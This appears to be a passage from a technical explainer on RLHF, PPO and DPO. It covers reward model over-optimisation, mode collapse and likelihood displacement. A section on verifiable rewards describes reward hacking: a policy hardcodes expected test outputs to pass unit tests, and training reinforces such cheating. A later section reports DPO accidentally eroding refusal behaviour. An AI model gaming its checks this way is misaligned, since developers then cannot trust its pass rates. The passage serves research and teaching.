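The sampled responses limit what the reward model can learn. If the SFT checkpoint never writes a 2,000-word answer, no comparison shows whether people would like one. When the policy starts writing answers that long, the reward model has to extrapolate.

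Policy training can also nearly erase a minority preference among raters, even when the reward model is well fitted. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so a well-fitted reward model represents the split accurately. By the formula for the best policy, if A and B start out equally probable, A ends up exp(0.41/β) times as probable as B. With β = 0.1, that is a factor of 58, so the policy chooses A over B 98% of the time.

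The scores also don't show why raters disagreed. Perhaps 40% of them consistently prefer B, or perhaps they all slightly prefer A and often choose carelessly. Both cases produce the same gap of 0.41, but the trained policy ignores a large group's preferences only in the first.

### Fitting and testing the scores

Training on new comparisons improves a reward model far more than repeated passes over old ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, however large the models were. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

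The loss favours any feature that predicts the raters' choices, including features that are only correlated with quality. Informative answers tend to be longer, for example, so a reward model can rank many pairs correctly by length. Raters also like answers that agree with them, and the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in the same way. Such shortcuts do little harm while the reward model only ranks existing answers, but they become harmful once a policy can raise its score by adding uninformative words.

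Developers test the reward model on pairs they kept out of training. In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, its scores matched the raters' choices on 75.8% of held-out Reddit pairs and on 71.6% of pairs of news summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on. They argue that the model may not actually be worse on news summaries, because raters agree with one another less often about them, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach. Developers therefore need to know how often raters agree with one another to judge whether an accuracy of 72% is excellent or poor.

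Even high accuracy on held-out pairs is a limited guide to the trained policy. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their expectation that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but the policy will come to produce responses that neither set contains. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 also use fixed sets of responses, so they share this limitation. Although a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, a high score does not show how long it is safe to train against it. A more direct test is to have people compare responses from a partly trained policy and check whether the reward model's scores still match their choices.

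### Training the policy

In each round of training, the reward model scores the policy's latest responses, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from those scores. Kirk and colleagues weighted the penalty with β = 0.05.

The score arrives only when the response is finished, so the program has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. PPO does this with a value function, an extra output that estimates the final reward from the text so far. The advantage A of a token measures how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, by maximising the average of

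$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the responses in this round. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, which removes the incentive for sudden jumps. The clip slows the change within each round, but it does not limit how much the policy can change over hundreds of rounds. The KL penalty limits that total change.

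This stage has more components than SFT, so it can fail in more ways. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 16 kinds of fault into training runs on arithmetic-style problems. Some corrupted the reward. Others made the policy repeat itself, made the KL divergence explode, or gave the value function wrong estimates. Their software detected faults from logged quantities such as reward, KL divergence, response length and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are). Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was 88% for obvious faults and 74% for subtle ones. For identifying the type of fault, the scores were 86% and 42%. These logs are therefore more useful for detecting a fault than for finding its cause. Faults that arise naturally may be even harder to diagnose, because the team kept only runs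 in which the fault had left the expected trace.

### Over-optimisation

Even when every component works, the policy's responses can start to get worse after some point in training while the reward model's scores keep rising. Measuring this requires judging responses from many stages of training, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing people with a model. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the true quality of a response. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which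 the optimisation did not use.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N selection by proxy score. For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the starting policy follows from N alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.

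The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

R is zero for the starting policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for the first steps of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

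Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N,

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-2bd=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R_{\max}=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\max}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-N score, but according to the formula, a/(2b) is the distance at which the score peaks.

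Gao and colleagues plot their constants without printing the values, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative:

| | Best-of-N (a = 0.6, b = 0.15) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 16 | 148 |

In the best-of-N column, the gold score peaks at about 147 responses. Choosing among 22,000 would lower it to 0.45.

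The peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the constants, because their ratio appears in an exponent. If b falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the KL divergence at the peak rises from 20 to 106. The same proportional change in b raises the best-of-N peak only from 4 to 7. It would therefore be risky to use estimates of a and b from a short reinforcement learning run to calculate when a long one should stop.

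Average scores change smoothly as the number of samples grows, but scores on a single question can change erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top response was a pothole, and both scores were high.

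### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the true score gains only the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of what the proxy gains. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. The true score still rises for as long as the proxy score does, however, so noise of this kind cannot produce a fall.

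Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training pairs. Length, for example, may indicate quality in the training data but not outside it, while the reward model still gives longer responses higher scores. On this view, b measures how badly the scores fail on unfamiliar responses. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that b decreases smoothly as reward models get larger.

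Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with.

The experiment probably leaves out some errors that human raters make. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels can fail to reproduce them, but the labels are correct by definition. Human raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A policy can exploit these rating mistakes even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

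### How much optimisation the data supports

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons helped, but gave no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

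$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves by K cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with access to every true reward. For the best of 1,000 responses, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. A perfect judge would gain about 3.2, so this limit is fairly tight. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n).

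K should therefore grow like log M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which the judge's score peaked. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. Only the larger proxies showed a clear difference between √(log M) and log M. The same pattern appeared, with more scatter, when simulated rater noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Because the simulated errors were independent of one another, this suggests that the pattern holds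 when raters are careless, but not that it holds when they share biases.

Developers cannot yet use the rule to set a KL budget for PPO. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same improvement, so a budget measured with one method does not apply to the other.

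Over-optimisation still occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

### When a KL penalty fails to help

The usual defence against over-optimisation is a larger KL penalty. In the one experiment where Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it acted only as early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, but the penalised runs stopped at a lower divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score with no measurable improvement in the gold score. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

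The penalty has this weakness because KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of what changed. Harmless rewording can increase the divergence a lot, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour considerably. The penalised objective also still includes the proxy score, so among policies with the same divergence from the reference model, it ranks the one with the highest proxy score first, even if that score is wrong.

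A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the reward model to decide when to stop training. The most reliable evidence is new human comparisons between checkpoints. A second reward model, not used to train the policy, is cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data.

Another remedy is to stop part of the way, collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, and fit a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds adds

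$$b\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold score. In the illustrative reinforcement learning example, two rounds in place of one would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 1.52. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The reasoning behind it is sound, though: new comparisons cover the responses on which the old reward model was guessing.

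### Loss of diversity

An RLHF-trained assistant that is asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. This is called mode collapse. It matters for writing fiction, generating training data, and sampling many attempts in the hope that one succeeds.

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike from the RLHF model than from the SFT model, both in wording and in meaning as measured by text embeddings. A test based on whether sentences contradicted or implied one another showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the RLHF summaries were slightly more alike than the SFT ones. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not make summaries more alike across posts, so the reward model alone cannot explain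 that effect.

The result covers short summaries. In initial tests on general instructions, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones. The same study also found that RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF's performance also dropped less than SFT's on instructions with several dependent steps, which differed most from the training data.

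In these experiments, a larger KL penalty further reduced diversity and also reduced quality, even though it should have helped by keeping the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues do not explain why.

Mode collapse may come partly from the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately, using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The more typical response still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the effect was highly statistically significant with each of the two base models used to measure typicality.

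To see what this does to a policy, write the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Inserting it into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model is three times as likely to produce the first as the second. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. With α = 0.5 and the same β, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 729 to 1.

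*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they do not show how strong the effect is in practice. Calling the preference a "bias" is also debatable, because typical text may be easier to read and a rater who values clarity is not making a mistake. The preference narrows outputs either way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the preference for conventional text, and that more comparisons do not remove it. In its experiments, SFT did not consistently narrow outputs, but left them too uniform or too varied depending on the model and the dataset.

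Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. When a prompt asks for five responses with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied list. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly, and about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not contribute to this gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well, and sometimes better.

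### When a program checks the answer

RLVR removes the causes of several of these failures. There are no raters to disagree, and no learned score to reward length, agreement with the user or typical wording. A correct proof checker is as reliable on unusual proofs as on ordinary ones, so the policy cannot move into a region where the scores become unreliable.

Reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, can still occur because the program checks only part of what the developer wants. A program that compares final answers accepts a lucky guess after faulty reasoning. Code can pass three unit tests by having the three expected outputs written into it.

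A policy learns more of this cheating when the task is harder. Suppose a model solves a problem properly in 10% of its attempts and fools the checker in 1%. Training on only the accepted attempts gives a model that cheats 9% of the time. If the model solves a harder problem properly in only 0.1% of attempts and still fools the checker in 1%, that figure rises to 91%. Difficult tasks with weak tests are therefore the most dangerous combination, and a rising pass rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

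The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, described in connection with emergent misalignment, confirms that real coding environments can reinforce cheating. It does not show how often a model would discover ways to cheat unaided, because the researchers had told the model about some. Developers can look for cheating by running solutions that passed the original tests against additional tests not used in training, and reading a sample of those that fail.

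Diversity can shrink under RLVR as well, even though the reward treats all accepted answers alike. Consider a simple policy with one adjustable score θ_y for each complete answer y, from which a softmax computes the probabilities. If z is the current success rate, the gradient of the average reward for a correct answer is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y\mid x)\,(1-z)$$

A correct answer with a probability of 40% therefore gains score four times as fast as one with 10%, and its lead grows at every step. Selecting correct samples once would keep their proportions, but repeated gradient steps favour whichever solution was already common. A real network shares its weights among all answers, so the effect will not follow this formula exactly. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is one study of this problem. A developer can check for it by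 comparing the success rate of single attempts with the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. If the success rate rises while the share of problems solved falls, the policy has become more reliable on problems it could already solve and has lost solutions to others.

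## Training directly on preference pairs

RLHF fits a reward model and then trains a policy to score well on it. DPO combines the two steps by using the policy as its own reward model, so the only training step is fitting the policy to the preference pairs. This removes the separate reward scores, the value function and sampling during training, along with the faults they can introduce. The remaining failures occur mostly because a set of pairs determines little about the rest of the policy's behaviour.

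### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. Substituting the formula for the best policy π* into that objective gives, for any policy π and a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the single best policy, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

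Rafailov and colleagues then take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in each reward and cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

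The last step replaces the unknown π* with the trainable policy π_θ and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices, which gives the DPO loss. A response's βΔ_θ, β times the change in its log-probability, now acts as its reward and is known as the implicit reward.

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

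The factor in front is 0.5 at the start of training. It approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and 0 for pairs it already separates well. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model degenerated. The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes act on the same model weights, so the second can outweigh the first and make the chosen response less likely.

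### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions. For this to hold, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the comparisons must be unlimited and come from the reference model. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, the policy must be able to represent π*, and training must minimise each loss exactly.

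Real training violates all of these conditions. With finite data, each pair constrains one difference between two responses, and there are far more possible responses than pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a minimal example. Two raters disagree about which of responses A and B is better, and nobody has compared a third response, C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor. If A and B started out equally likely, a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and C 98%.

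Preference pairs often come from other models. When no SFT checkpoint matches the source of the pairs, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. The DPO loss has no separate penalty for drifting from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the ideal solution, not during training. Limited model capacity has less obvious effects, which can favour either method.

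### Likelihood displacement

Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20 | −24 | −4 |
| Rejected | −22 | −40 | −18 |

The loss before training is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Afterwards it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-4-(-18)]\big)=-\log\sigma(1.4)=0.22$$

The DPO loss has fallen, but the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than before training (e⁴ ≈ 55). The SFT loss on the same response would have risen from 20 to 24.

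The lost probability may go to paraphrases of the chosen response, to responses with the opposite meaning, or to text unlike either the chosen or the rejected response. The DPO loss is 0.22 in all three cases. The exact wording of the chosen response started with a probability of only two in a billion, so a drop in that probability hardly matters by itself. But the same weight changes can also make similar responses less likely, and together those may have been most of the model's previous output.

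In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measure likelihood displacement by the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

To find the cause, they reduced DPO to a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. Preferring "Yes" to "No" was harmless by comparison. The token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, but the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". These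 figures are averages over ten prompts, each trained on separately. Other researchers had attributed the effect to long responses, large numbers of examples or the SFT stage before DPO, but it appeared here with one example and one token, and also in base models that had skipped SFT.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model scores its next token. Each token z has a vector W_z, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden state in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which changes the score of every other token in proportion to

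$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose the token vectors have two components, negation and emphasis, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (2, 2) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). The negation they share cancels, leaving only a push towards less emphasis. Moving the hidden state three units in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 6 and that of "No" by 3, and leaves "Yes" unchanged. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they become 46%, 0.3% and 54%. "No" is now 171 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer. In a real network, training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps the chosen token, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

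For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,\,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A high CHES score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, the researchers trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

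The two responses in a preference pair are often very similar. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the UltraFeedback dataset in which the chosen response was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler." and the rejected response was the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a". In another pair, both responses were "Female." An identical pair is harmless because the two halves of its gradient cancel. Near-duplicates are worse because the model can keep lowering the loss by separating two answers that should both be likely.

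### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each of a set of prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

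DPO on these pairs lowered the Gemma model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the Llama model's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. No pair favoured a non-refusal over a refusal, but for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so these pairs were like "No" against "Never" with longer responses. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

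Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data by CHES, adjusted for length because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset and no training. The main drawback is that the filter discards at least 85% of the comparisons, and the result covers only one narrow task. Because DPO often improves general instruction-following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

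Another option is to keep all the pairs and add the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a weight α. In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.47 while the SFT loss rose by 4. With any α above about 0.12, the combined loss would have risen, so training would not have favoured that change. In the refusal experiment, the added term also prevented the drop in the refusal rate, though filtering raised the rate further. However, the model again imitates the chosen responses in full, including any faults.

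DPO-Shift changes the comparison itself. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

With f = 0.5, a fall of 4 in the chosen log-probability lowers the loss only if the rejected log-probability falls by more than 8. Yang and colleagues prove that one training step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO does whenever the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses point in broadly the same direction, which was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. DPO-Shift also reduces the margin between the two responses, so the model separates good from bad less sharply. They therefore recommend values of f close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

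A falling chosen probability is not always a fault, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that if SFT has already trained the reference model on the chosen responses, they are roughly samples from it. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)\big]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average chosen response must lose probability as soon as the policy changes. In the paper's summarisation experiments, quality rose as the probability of the chosen responses began to fall, and dropped only after that probability had fallen a long way. Developers should therefore record the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, not just the difference between them. If both fall, developers can tell benign from catastrophic displacement by sampling new responses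 and reading what has gained probability instead.

### When every label agrees

If a share p of raters prefers the chosen response, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.1, this gap is 46 for a 99% majority. For a unanimous preference, it is infinite for every β. In the unanimous case, a larger β still means the policy has to move less for a given fall in the loss, but it no longer sets a point where the policy should stop.

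Most datasets record only one judgment per pair, so most pairs appear unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that a single judgment is easily mistaken for a certain preference, which makes the policy overfit regardless of the KL weight. A reward model fitted to the same labels is also pushed to widen the gaps between its scores. Once its training ends, though, those scores are fixed and finite, so the KL penalty can counteract them while the policy trains.

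Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in response, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its objective is the probability that a response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can swamp the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. On preference pairs, the objective becomes a squared loss with a fixed target:

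$$\Big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big]^2$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. In the worked example, the gap grew from 0 to 14, which lowered the DPO loss but raised the IPO loss from 25 to 81. Some papers define the target as 1/β, so a value of β that works in one implementation may be wrong in another.

According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO could overfit where IPO did not. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed improvement that IPO targets may be too small to reverse the order of two responses if the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, a rejected response that starts out more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the chosen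 one is still more likely when the IPO loss reaches zero.

IPO also leaves displacement possible, because its loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses but not their total. Changes of −4 and −9 meet the target as well as +3 and −2 do. Razin and colleagues found the same single-prompt failures with IPO as with DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if the comparisons do not cover every response, the IPO loss can be at its minimum while the policy is arbitrarily far from the reference model.

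### Probability on responses nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct a case with three possible responses and one comparison, in which the first response beat the second:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

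The DPO loss is at its minimum once the second response has zero probability, whether the rest goes to the first response or the third. PPO cannot end up in the middle row, because its KL penalty keeps the third response's probability at zero. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

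The proof shows that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training will find it. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The separately trained reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same problem in a toy model of text generation with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method whose loss stops at a fixed margin) all moved substantial probability to unseen sequences and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

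Raheja and Pochhi summarise the theory in terms of coverage. Methods that train on fixed pairs are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers the responses of every policy that training might consider. Online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best policy's responses, because its KL penalty applies to the responses the current policy generates.

One remedy, as in RLHF, is to collect new comparisons during training. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates responses, a judge compares them, and DPO continues on the new pairs. Each round requires more sampling and labelling, which loses much of DPO's simplicity, and a learned judge can bring back the errors of a reward model. HyPO, a hybrid method, applies the DPO loss to the old pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate a KL penalty, so it needs no new labels.

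Displacement can still occur with on-policy pairs. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model being trained, which is why so many of them contained two refusals. As a model becomes more consistent, its samples become more alike, and pairs of similar responses are the ones that cause displacement. Developers therefore need to check that the two responses in each on-policy pair differ in the intended way.

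### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as quality does in RLHF.

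With small values of β, the models performed best after only a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so this isn't ordinary overfitting from repeated examples. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO kept the KL divergence lower at the same β and was less prone to the decline, which hardly appeared in the largest model.

In this experiment, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the experiment does not establish which law is right.

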